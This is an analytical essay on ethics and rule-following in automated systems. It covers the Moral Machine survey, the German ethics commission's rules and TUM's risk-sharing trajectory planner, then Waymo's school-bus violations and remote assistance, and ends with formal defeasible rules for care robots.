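The most famous problem in machine ethics involves a car that cannot avoid killing someone and must choose whom. For example, its brakes fail and it must either hit three elderly people on a crossing or swerve and kill its three passengers. The cars in Tempe and San Francisco faced no such choice, since braking sooner or staying still would have protected the pedestrian without endangering anyone else. But cars divide risk between people all the time, such as when they choose how much room to leave a cyclist. Some engineers now treat the dilemma as an extreme case of that everyday choice.

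### The Moral Machine survey

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, put such dilemmas to the public on a website that opened in June 2016. They collected 39.61 million decisions from over 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Each dilemma showed two outcomes of an unavoidable crash, and the visitor clicked on the preferable one. A session had 13 dilemmas, 12 of them drawn from about 26 million possibilities. The dilemmas varied nine factors:

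- the victims' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status
- whether they were passengers or pedestrians
- whether the pedestrians were crossing legally
- whether the car had to swerve to spare them

Respondents most strongly preferred sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Averaged over the other factors, the probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for young characters than for old ones. This preference was much weaker in a group of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a mainly Latin American group. The respondents chose to take part and may not represent their countries, so Awad and colleagues advise policymakers not to treat the results as decisive.

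A more serious objection is that the survey gave respondents information no car has, including everyone's age and exactly who would die. Awad and colleagues call this certainty "technologically unrealistic" and say they needed it to keep the project manageable. Uber's software, by contrast, could not consistently classify Elaine Herzberg as either a vehicle or a bicycle.

Uncertainty about who will die also changes the moral question. Suppose one option is certain to kill one person and the other gives each of two people a 40 per cent chance of dying. The second option causes fewer deaths on average (0.8 rather than 1) but endangers more people. If a preference for sparing more lives was measured only in cases where every death is certain, it does not settle which option is better.

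### The German rule against choosing by personal features

The ninth rule of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by the transport minister, prohibits any distinction by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution when an accident is unavoidable. It also forbids offsetting victims against one another, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Awad and colleagues later reported that sparing the young was one of the public's strongest preferences, and they warn that governments that give children no special status should expect a strong backlash the first time a car sacrifices some.

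The commission also concluded that nobody can program an ethically unquestionable choice between one life and another, because the right choice depends on the situation and on unpredictable behaviour. It wanted cars designed to avoid such dilemmas, and noted that no technology could yet reliably predict the consequences of an accident. A group of experts advising the European Commission went further in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020). One of the report's 20 recommendations is to manage dilemmas through shared principles for distributing risk.

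### How the planner chooses a path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned these recommendations into software at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). The journal Nature Machine Intelligence published the work in February 2023. Unlike the ethically compliant planners described earlier, which treat ethics as a constraint, this one mostly treats it as a cost to weigh against speed and comfort. It repeats four steps every 0.1 seconds:

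1. Generate many candidate paths for the next two seconds and estimate the risk that each one puts on each person.
2. Sort the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. Keep only those at the best level available.
3. Calculate a cost for each remaining path.
4. Start along the cheapest path, then plan again.

A person's risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probability comes from a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path and how far they may stray from it. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and represents the chance of a serious injury, estimated from American crash records. It depends mainly on how abruptly the collision changes a person's velocity. For road user A, hit by B, the change is

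Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α),

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. If a 1,500-kilogram car travelling at 10 metres per second hits a standing pedestrian who weighs 75 kilograms, the pedestrian's velocity changes by 9.5 metres per second and the car's by only 0.5. The model has separate versions for people inside vehicles and for unprotected people such as cyclists. It leaves out age and gender, as the German rule requires.

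The planner then combines the risks in one formula, given here as Geisslinger and colleagues define it:

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R.

Each w is a weight that somebody has to choose, and each J stands for a principle:

- J_B, the Bayes principle, is the average risk per person. Minimising it reduces total risk, as a utilitarian would.
- J_E, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between two people.
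- J_M, the maximin principle, gives priority to the worst-off, an idea from John Rawls. It is the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 to reduce its influence.
- J_R, the responsibility principle, subtracts part of the risk to people who created the danger, for example by breaking a traffic rule.

The responsibility term, J_R, has the same weight as the Bayes term, J_B, so that the planner counts less of a responsible person's risk but is never rewarded for increasing it. This works only if both terms are averages, and in the 2022 version J_R is a sum. With ten people present, each person's risk counts for a tenth in J_B, so subtracting more than a tenth of someone's risk would reward the planner for endangering that person. Dividing both terms by the number of people avoids this problem.

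When valid paths exist, the planner compares them on lost time and discomfort as well as risk. Otherwise, it compares paths on risk alone. The maximum acceptable risk can determine whether the car overtakes a cyclist or stays behind. This maximum cannot be zero, because the car would then never move.

### A choice between two paths

Suppose the car can take path A or path B past a pedestrian and a cyclist, with no difference in speed or comfort and no risk to its passengers.

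| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to the pedestrian | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 0.02 | 0 |
| Total risk | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Highest risk to one person | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Difference in risk | 0 | 0.03 |

Minimising total risk favours path B, while protecting the person at greatest risk and equalising risk both favour path A. If the planner uses only the Bayes and equality terms, it takes path B when the equality weight is less than a sixth of the Bayes weight, and path A when it is more.

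The planner's maximin term helps less here, because it compares harm instead of risk. If a collision would injure either person equally badly on either path, the term is the same for both paths. If a collision on path B would be slightly worse, the term favours path A even if that collision is extremely unlikely.

All the principles depend on accurate sensing. If the car fails to detect the pedestrian, path A appears to put a risk of 0.02 on the cyclist and path B no risk on anyone, so every principle favours path B, which exposes the undetected pedestrian to the highest risk in the table. Smaller errors can also change the car's choice. If the car overestimates the pedestrian's risk on path B by more than a third, even a planner that minimises total risk will take path A.

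A coarse harm model can also make the car choose the wrong path. Suppose the pedestrian is frail and would suffer 2.5 times the harm the model predicts. The true total risk is then 0.07 for path A and 0.075 for path B, so a car that minimises total risk should take path A, but it still takes path B. The model would need to account for frailty, which is closely related to the personal features that the German commission said cars must ignore. Although a rule against valuing people differently by age is easy to defend, ignoring age when predicting injuries is harder to defend because it understates the danger to old people.

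### Results in 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran all three in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded on real roads and some designed to be dangerous, and weighted the ethical principles equally. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the researchers left out the responsibility principle.

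They looked at the 100 highest risks in each group of people, because most of the others were close to zero. Both planners that considered risk lowered it for everyone compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner also put much less risk on other road users than the selfish one did, especially on pedestrians and cyclists, but slightly more on the car itself.

This comparison favours the ethical planner, because it uses the same risk estimates that the planner is designed to minimise. The simulated accidents are a better test of the estimated probabilities, and in them total harm to other road users was about the same with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccurate risk estimates and the small number of accidents. The results therefore provide stronger support for taking risk into account than for any particular way of sharing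 it.

They are also relevant to the German ban on offsetting victims. In the doctoral dissertation *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Geisslinger argues that minimising casualties can be compatible with the ban if nobody yet knows who the victims will be and each person's risk falls to the same extent. The planner lowered every group's risk compared with the standard planner, but not equally, so on a strict reading it does not meet this condition.

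### Whether the risk estimates are reliable

In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) used the same prediction network in a later planner. They found that its predictions were often physically impossible and that it was overconfident, particularly about the first moments it predicted. When a prediction exceeded an acceleration limit, they replaced it with one that assumed constant speed and rate of turn.

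Overconfident predictions can make the algorithm estimate a large risk as almost zero. Suppose the network predicts that a pedestrian will pass 2 metres clear of the car. If its predictions have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the chance that the pedestrian is at least 2 metres closer than predicted is 2.3 per cent. If the network gives a standard deviation of half a metre instead, the estimated chance is 0.003 per cent, about 700 times lower. A confident but wrong prediction has the same effect. Uber's software predicted that Herzberg would travel along the next lane, and a planner that relied on this prediction would have assigned her very little risk, whatever its weights.

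Judgements of responsibility need even more information. Geisslinger describes a vehicle that seems at fault because the car's sensors cannot reach the other vehicle it is reacting to. Geisslinger and colleagues also mention a pedestrian who runs into the road to escape an attacker. The sensors may detect this person perfectly, but the car will probably treat the escape as carelessness. They reply that errors are unavoidable and do not justify leaving ethics out of the software. This is a fair defence of estimating risk, but a weaker defence of the responsibility principle, which they have not tested and which can reduce a person's protection because of a mistaken judgement.

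### Computing time

Geisslinger timed a prototype on one core of a laptop processor. Ordinary planning took about 1.1 milliseconds per candidate path. Estimating risk added 1.3 milliseconds and assessing responsibility 0.3. In each cycle, the software also needed 85 milliseconds to predict the movements of five road users and 22 to calculate where they could legally go. With 100 candidate paths, the total is

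100 × 2.7 + 107 = 377 milliseconds,

nearly four times the 100 milliseconds between plans. At 50 km/h, the car travels more than 5 metres in that time.

Evaluating the ethical formula accounts for about 0.1 per cent of the added time. Most of the rest is spent estimating collision probabilities and harm, and checking for obstacles such as road edges. Each path can be evaluated separately, so several processors could share this work. Geisslinger says the software needs to be rewritten in a language suited to real-time use.

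Looking only two seconds ahead also limits the algorithm at higher speeds. Uber's car needed 2.1 seconds to stop within its braking limits, so a planner that looked two seconds ahead would have predicted the collision slightly too late for that.

### Who should set the weights

Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights open and want society to agree on them. To show how this might work, Geisslinger asked 247 people nine questions about how to divide risk between two people, then averaged the answers to obtain weights. Most respondents gave equality little weight and preferred to minimise total risk, but they were split between that and protecting the worst-off. The sample was not representative, and Geisslinger acknowledges that an average is a compromise that respondents might not accept.

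Carmakers have a reason to choose differently, because passengers prefer cars that protect them first. Geisslinger suggests that regulators could require companies to disclose how their software meets ethical requirements, or test cars in scenarios where the principles conflict. Such tests would not require companies to reveal their code.

*Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (Kirchmair and Paulo, 2023) raised a more basic objection. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, it argues that the planner takes some principles out of context and that the principles directly oppose each other in some scenarios. The choice between paths A and B is one such scenario. Geisslinger responds that every principle, used alone, gives unacceptable answers in some cases. This is a good reason to consider several principles, but it doesn't justify any particular set of weights.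 Adding the terms together can also hide that one principle has overruled another, so a planner of this kind should record each term separately.

### Whether dilemmas matter in practice

Awad and colleagues say it is extremely hard to estimate how often dilemmas occur, since drivers who die cannot describe their choices and survivors may not realise they had a choice. They argue that society needs rules for dilemmas however rare they are. Paulo and Kirchmair agree in a book on self-driving cars. They hold that the public has to decide whom cars should save, as Hölzer (2025) reports in *Enter Technico*.

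Geisslinger applies the same risk principles in all traffic, so dilemmas need no separate rule. A car driving between a lorry and a cyclist, for example, increases the risk to the cyclist if it moves toward the bicycle and to its own passengers if it moves toward the lorry. Such choices are far more common than brake failures that force a choice between two groups of victims, so they probably affect more people.

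The dilemma remains, however. Suppose the car must kill either one person or two others, and all three deaths would be certain and equally harmful. The equality and maximin terms are then the same for both options, and the Bayes term favours killing the one. A company that adopts the formula is therefore programming a choice that the German commission thought nobody could program beyond ethical dispute, and it should be ready to defend that choice even if its cars never face it.

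### Later planners and road tests

Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that the 2023 planner estimates risk only from the car's own viewpoint. A car that cuts in from another driver's blind spot may rate the manoeuvre as safe because it has data on both vehicles, even though the other driver does not know it is coming. Their planner also estimates how uncertain other road users are about what the car will do. They tested three versions in 683 simulated scenarios of junctions, merging traffic and an American motorway. One version minimised the car's own risk, another minimised only other people's risk, and the third minimised the average of the two.

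Compared with the selfish version, the averaging version put 7.5 to 8.7 per cent more risk on the car and reduced the risk to others by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The average distance travelled differed by less than 2 per cent between the two. The version that considered only other people did worst overall, because it put so much risk on the car. Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set other drivers' uncertainty by hand, since models of what drivers expect are still at an early stage. The simulated drivers also did not react to the car. The averaging version minimises a form of total risk and gives no special protection to the worst-off.

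Other researchers have tried to avoid fixed weights. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes an earlier planner that ranks road users by priority and reduces their risks in that order. This removes the weights, but someone still has to decide the ranking. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) proposes judging planned paths by how well they fit the reasons of the people affected, who may rank safety, legality and efficiency differently.

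There is still no evidence of how the ethical planner performs on real roads. TUM (2023) announced that its researchers had tested the planner only in simulation and would try it on EDGAR, a converted Volkswagen. Geisslinger's dissertation, which the university accepted in April 2024, still lists the vehicle test as future work. All About Industries (2026) reported in June that EDGAR had completed a drive through Berlin, doing all the driving itself within a defined area of use. That drive tested a new method for testing autonomous vehicles, so it doesn't show how the ethical planner would perform in traffic.

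## Waymo robotaxis and stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026

Most driving involves no dilemma, but a car must still follow traffic laws, some of which have exceptions that are hard for a machine to recognise. During the 2025–26 school year, driverless taxis in Austin, Texas, repeatedly broke a rule that protects children by driving past school buses that had stopped to let them on or off. The taxis belonged to Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. The incidents caused no known collisions, but they continued after Waymo said it had fixed the software.

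### What the Texas rule requires

The Texas *Transportation Code* requires a driver approaching from either direction to stop for a school bus that has stopped to pick up or drop off a student and has its warning signals on. The driver must then wait until the bus moves off, the bus driver signals to go on, or the warning signals stop. A first offence carries a fine of $500 to $1,250. Logicians describe a rule like this, which holds unless a stated exception applies, as defeasible.

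To follow the rule, a car has to recognise the signals. Texas law, as published by FindLaw, requires a school bus to have four alternately flashing red lights, two at the front and two at the back. Stop arms, which are stop signs that swing out from the side of the bus, are optional, so a car cannot rely on seeing one. Because the lights flash, one may be dark in a single camera image, so the software has to compare several images. A bus may also flash its lights while staff hand out food to students. Read literally, the law does not require a car to stop in that case, because nobody is getting on or off, but a car could hardly tell the difference and would do better to stop.

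The car also has to determine whether the rule applies to its lane. A driver on a separate roadway may keep going, but roadways count as separate only if they are divided by a physical barrier, a space closed to vehicles or a clearly marked dividing section. A left-turn lane down the middle does not make them separate. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that states also differ on whether drivers must stop on four-lane roads and roads with medians, so a company that operates in several states needs several versions of the rule.

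It can be just as hard to recognise when the duty to stop has ended. A wave from the bus driver may mean that the waiting cars can go, or that a child should cross in front of them. A car that cannot tell which can stay where it is, because the bus will normally leave within a minute or two. There is therefore very little time pressure, and the difficulty is almost entirely in sensing the scene and understanding its context.

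### The fault behind the December 2025 recall

Waymo explained the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are programmed not to hold up priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. When a car was waiting for a school bus, the software could classify it as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would drive on. Both rules are sensible, but the software wrongly put clearing the road ahead of waiting for the school bus.

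The rule about priority vehicles predated the fault, which appeared only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users intended to do. Waymo's first known case came on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued while the stop arm was still out. Engineers identified the cause in October, and Waymo updated its cars between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December, Waymo filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles that already had the new software.

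An NHTSA official noted in an email to Waymo on 24 November that the Austin school district had counted 19 violations (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district said that five of the November incidents came after Waymo had announced a software update, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. Some of the cars involved may not have had the update yet, since Waymo took nearly two weeks to install it. This delay cannot explain an incident on 19 December, when a Waymo car moved through an opposing lane as a child was about to cross the road to a waiting bus.

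By late January the district's count had reached 23. Atlanta schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. That was three months before the faulty release, so any violations before the release must have had another cause.

The district counted four more violations in about two months after the update, compared with 19 in roughly the first three months of the school year, which suggests that violations became rarer. But NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 and said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This can be consistent with the district's figures because NHTSA's inquiry was not confined to Austin. NHTSA had not published its total, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the rate fell. Waymo says it has received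 no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry will examine whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

### The wrong answer on 12 January 2026

One of the later incidents, which the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs from video, had a different cause. Just before 8 a.m. on a clear, dry day, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The street has two through-lanes each way and a left-turn lane, but no median, so drivers in both directions had to stop.

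An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance staff, who advise the car but do not drive it: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car then passed the bus in the lane beside the Waymo. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them with human drivers.

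Some press reports went further than the NTSB. *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (Shepardson, 2026) reported that the passing cars had prompted the Waymo to query the agent, but the NTSB gives only the order of events. The headline of School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) sounds like a final verdict. The NTSB has established that the agent's answer was wrong, but its account is preliminary and does not explain why the agent gave it. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety engineer Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which means 2027 at the earliest. The NTSB has also begun to examine another Austin violation, from 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

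The November update may have worked on 12 January, since the car remained stopped for the bus until the agent replied. Waymo had corrected the order of the car's rules, but the car still depended on someone knowing that the school bus rule applied.

### Remote assistance as an answer to the context limit

Waymo's agents can watch live video from the car's outside cameras, rewind it, and view a three-dimensional picture of what the software has detected, according to the company's *Fleet response* (2024). The car sends them specific questions, such as which lane a row of cones is meant to close. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. Waymo told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that an exchange usually takes only seconds, after which the agent is free to help another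 car.

That is far too slow when a child runs into the road, but fast enough for a car that is already stopped. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, raises the question of whether a slow connection gave the agent in the Austin case outdated information. This seems unlikely. The agent was in Michigan, and a delay of 0.15 seconds, or even several seconds, would not have hidden signals that stayed on the whole time.

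An agent who answers the car's questions has an easier job in one respect than the safety operator in Tempe, who had to notice herself that the software was wrong. But the agent can help only when the software detects its own uncertainty. In the fault that led to the recall, the software determined that driving on was correct, so nothing triggered a request for help.

All seven companies that the senator's office questioned said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The office doubts this because of the Austin case, and the doubt is justified for questions of this type. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect an obstacle there, but it is much harder for the car to reject an answer about something it was unsure of.

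It can still avoid treating the answer as certain. Let p be the car's estimate, before it asks, of the probability that the signals are on, and let e be the probability that an agent answers wrongly. After a "No", the probability that the signals are on is

p × e / (p × e + (1 − p) × (1 − e)).

Suppose the car is 90 per cent sure that the signals are on, and agents are wrong once in 100 answers. After an agent answers "No", the probability that the signals are on is still about 8 per cent. If passing a bus illegally is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should keep waiting unless that probability is below about 1 per cent. A second "No" from another agent would bring it down to about 0.1 per cent, provided the two agents' errors are independent, which they may not be if both are watching the same unclear video.

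It would make sense to ask for a second opinion only after a "No", because a mistaken "No" sends the car past the children, while a mistaken "Yes" only delays it. Waymo has not published how often its agents are wrong, and none of the seven companies would tell the senator's office how often agents intervene.

Remote assistance can also run short of people. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at a time for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43. This is enough when cars have problems at different times, but not when many have the same problem at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some requested confirmation from an agent before crossing. Waymo (2026) says in a filing to a California regulator that from about 5 p.m. the requests far exceeded the usual number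 and answers took longer, so some cars waited at junctions and added to the congestion.

The 829 cars in the area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in 11 hours, though Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of these. The company has since added a way to notify its whole fleet that an area has lost power. This reduces the number of questions from the cars, because one notice can replace hundreds of separate answers.

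Agents also cannot drive a Waymo car out of trouble. A police officer had to get in and move the one that blocked the ambulance in Austin, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026).

Waymo says its cars are in charge of the driving at all times. Koopman's *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* objects that being in charge of a task does not mean performing all of it. The Austin case supports this objection. The agent never touched the controls but settled the one fact that determined whether the car was required to stop. Waymo shares the responsibility because it chose the wording of the question and decided that a single answer would be enough.

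### Restricting where and when the cars drive

If a car cannot apply a rule reliably, its operator can narrow its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is allowed to drive, to exclude situations where the rule matters. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop running its cars while students were travelling to and from school, until it could show that the cars would obey the law. Atlanta made a similar request. Such a restriction depends only on time and location, so it works even if the software consistently misidentifies school buses.

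Waymo refused, saying it believed the update had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. If the restricted periods were two hours in the morning and two in the afternoon on 180 school days, they would total 720 hours, about 8 per cent of the year. But these are busy hours, and some passengers would have switched to human drivers, who according to Waymo cause more injuries. Koopman mentions less drastic options, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or avoiding school buses by using the online services that track them.

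Waymo has restricted its cars' driving because of other hazards. After finding that they might drive into standing water on faster roads, it limited their use in bad weather while it worked on a permanent solution, according to a recall notice from NHTSA. It also stopped freeway driving twice in spring 2026 because cars had entered construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In April, six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way.

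Waymo said that in the Bay Area cases the software may not have recognised the construction zone, or may have prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards. The second possibility resembles the school-bus fault, in which the software also ranked a reasonable aim above a more important one. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles, changed the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November 2026, after three entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo said the incidents near the construction site involved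 no collisions or injuries. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The California restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

In both voluntary freeway stops, the company itself decided when its cars were ready to return. California's ban avoids that weakness, but it rules out every freeway journey because of a fault that appears near roadworks. Restricting the cars to freeways with no planned construction would rule out fewer journeys. However, it would depend on complete and up-to-date records of closures, and the cars would still meet unplanned closures.

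### What the injury figures measure

Waymo's main defence is its overall safety record. It analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). In its letter to Senator Markey, Waymo described an earlier analysis of 127 million miles, which found 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse. Such analyses compare Waymo's crashes per mile with an estimate for people driving in the same areas.

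Using the same areas matters because a national comparison would mix city streets with quiet rural roads. The human rate is still an estimate, since people do not report every minor crash, and the company did the analysis itself. Even so, the true human rate would have to be less than a fifth of the estimate for the 82 per cent advantage to disappear.

The record provides much less evidence about deaths. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year and roughly 40,000 people die on the roads, or about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles. With numbers that small, chance alone could make either robotaxis or human drivers look safer.

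It also says little about school buses. Suppose that one in every 1,000 injury crashes with human drivers involves passing a stopped school bus, and that Waymo's cars are ten times as dangerous as people in that situation but 82 per cent safer in all others. Their overall rate would be

0.999 × 0.18 + 0.001 × 10 = 0.19

of the human rate. The headline figure would fall from 82 to 81 per cent, and nobody would notice the problem.

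Koopman adds that Waymo keeps changing its software. If the violations were new in autumn 2025, the safe miles before then came from different software and did not predict how the new version would behave. Waymo's explanation that the August release introduced the fault supports this criticism. The total number of safe miles is still useful evidence of how well the company's engineering works over time, but each new release can introduce a fault that the earlier miles could not reveal.

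Comparing Waymo's cars directly with human drivers around school buses would require each group's number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week, more safely than people do. Koopman roughly estimates that they commit violations at perhaps ten times the human rate. Blad cites survey-based estimates that human drivers in the United States illegally pass stopped buses about 42 million times a year, and Austin's bus cameras have recorded thousands of violations, most of them by people. These figures don't settle the dispute, because neither side has published how many stopped buses each group encountered.

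### The child hit in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, California. She had minor injuries. The company said the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

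These figures imply that the car had a modest advantage in reaction time. If the car and the imagined driver both braked at 7 metres per second squared, the car began braking about 0.3 seconds earlier. At 17 mph a car travels 2.3 metres in that time, which matters to a child. The comparison is credible on this point, since people take longer to react.

But it starts when the girl appeared, with the car already travelling at 17 mph. An attentive driver who saw a school, other children, a crossing guard and a double-parked car might have slowed down before then. A car travelling at 15 mph and braking equally hard from the same point would have stopped just short of her. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over each metre. The square of this car's speed fell from 17² to 6², a drop of 253, while a car travelling at 15 mph needs to lose only 15², or 225,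 to stop.

This estimate is rough because the speeds are rounded. 17 mph was within the limit, which Newton, in *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary*, reports had risen from 15 to 25 mph about 40 feet (12 metres) before the crash site. The higher limit allowed the car to go faster, but other conditions on the street were reasons not to. NHTSA is investigating how Waymo intends its cars to behave near schools at the start and end of the day, and the NTSB has opened its own investigation.

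The collision also weakens a reassurance Waymo gave in its recall report, that a car passing a school bus could still detect and avoid people. A child who steps out from in front of a bus is hidden until the last moment. The girl behind the SUV was hidden in the same way, and the car hit her even though it detected her immediately.

### Whether fewer injuries can make up for the violations

A reader who commented on Koopman's article put the case for Waymo well. If driverless cars prevent many deaths and injuries but do worse in a few rare situations, the tradeoff may be worthwhile, particularly since most human drivers break several traffic laws a day. On a consequentialist view, taking the cars off the road to prevent violations that have hurt nobody could result in more people being injured, including children.

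Koopman replies in effect that a person who passed stopped school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence. The comparison is unfair to Waymo because its fleet drives over four million miles a week, about as much as 16,000 average American drivers, so it will commit more violations than any one person even if it drives better. But the comparison also understates the risk, since a careless person endangers the children on one route, while a software fault can affect every car in the fleet at once.

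The rule also lets a six-year-old cross a road without judging the speed of traffic, a benefit that injury figures do not measure. This works only if drivers stop almost every time, so each car that passes makes the crossing less dependable, whether or not a child is in the road. The five human drivers on East Oltorf Street did the same harm, but that does not excuse the sixth driver for passing too.

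Waymo's safety record supports allowing its service in general, but it is a weak reason for refusing the district's request, because the company could have kept most of the benefit and removed most of the risk by staying away from bus routes for a few hours a day. The injuries Waymo prevents elsewhere would justify the violations only if it could not prevent those injuries without committing the violations. Waymo could have argued that sending its passengers to human drivers during those hours would injure more people than it protected, but it would have needed figures for those hours and streets, not a national total.

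## Rules with exceptions and deadlines for care robots

The Texas school-bus rule has a trigger, a required response and exceptions. Engineers write rules for care robots in much the same form and call them SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. A robot that helps people dress or eat usually has seconds or minutes to act, and it can ask the person what they want.

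### From a principle to a rule

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team turns a broad principle into a rule. Ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users start from a principle such as autonomy. They choose something observable to stand for it, such as the person's assent, and match that to something the robot can do, such as recognise speech. Then they write the rule in a small formal language that people without technical training can read. If the robot lacks an ability that the rule needs, the team adds the ability or changes the rule. If they can do neither, they cancel the robot.

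A rule for a robot that helps someone dress might look like this:

```
when DressingStarted
then CloseCurtains within 60 seconds
unless personObjects
```

This is a defeasible rule. The start of dressing triggers it, and the robot must respond within a minute unless the exception applies.

The rule does not forbid the robot to close the curtains over an objection. An exception with no response of its own only switches the rule off, which leaves the robot free to do either. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, explain this with an everyday sentence. "Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome" does not mean that she misses it if she is in Rome, because she may attend remotely. To protect the person's choice, the designers have to complete the exception:

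```
unless personObjects then not CloseCurtains within 10 minutes
```

Exceptions can have their own exceptions. In the nursing-home rule that Troquard and colleagues translate into logic, a robot opens the curtains when someone asks. If the person is undressed, it refuses and explains why, but if the person is also highly distressed, it opens them anyway. The order of the exceptions matters because if the designers swapped them, the robot would open the curtains on a calm, undressed person and refuse a distressed one.

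### Three mornings with the curtain rule

On an ordinary morning, dressing starts and the person says nothing. If the curtains take 15 seconds to close, the robot has to start closing them within 45 seconds.

On another morning the television is on, and the robot's speech recognition misses the words "leave them open". The robot records no objection and closes the curtains, overriding the person even though it followed the rule correctly on the evidence it had. If it instead detects an objection that nobody made, it leaves the curtains open and someone undressed in view of the street.

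Suppose exposing someone to the street is five times as bad as closing the curtains against their wishes. The robot should then leave the curtains open only if the probability that the person objects to closing them is above the decision threshold of 5/6, or about 0.83. A long deadline can make up for poor sensing, because it gives the robot time to ask. This robot has most of a minute left, and asking might take ten seconds.

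On a third morning, the person is silent when dressing starts and objects 20 seconds later. In the formal version of the language that Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024) use in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, an exception counts only if it holds at the moment of the trigger, so this objection comes too late. The designers might add a second rule:

```
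when PersonObjects then not CloseCurtains within 10 minutes
```

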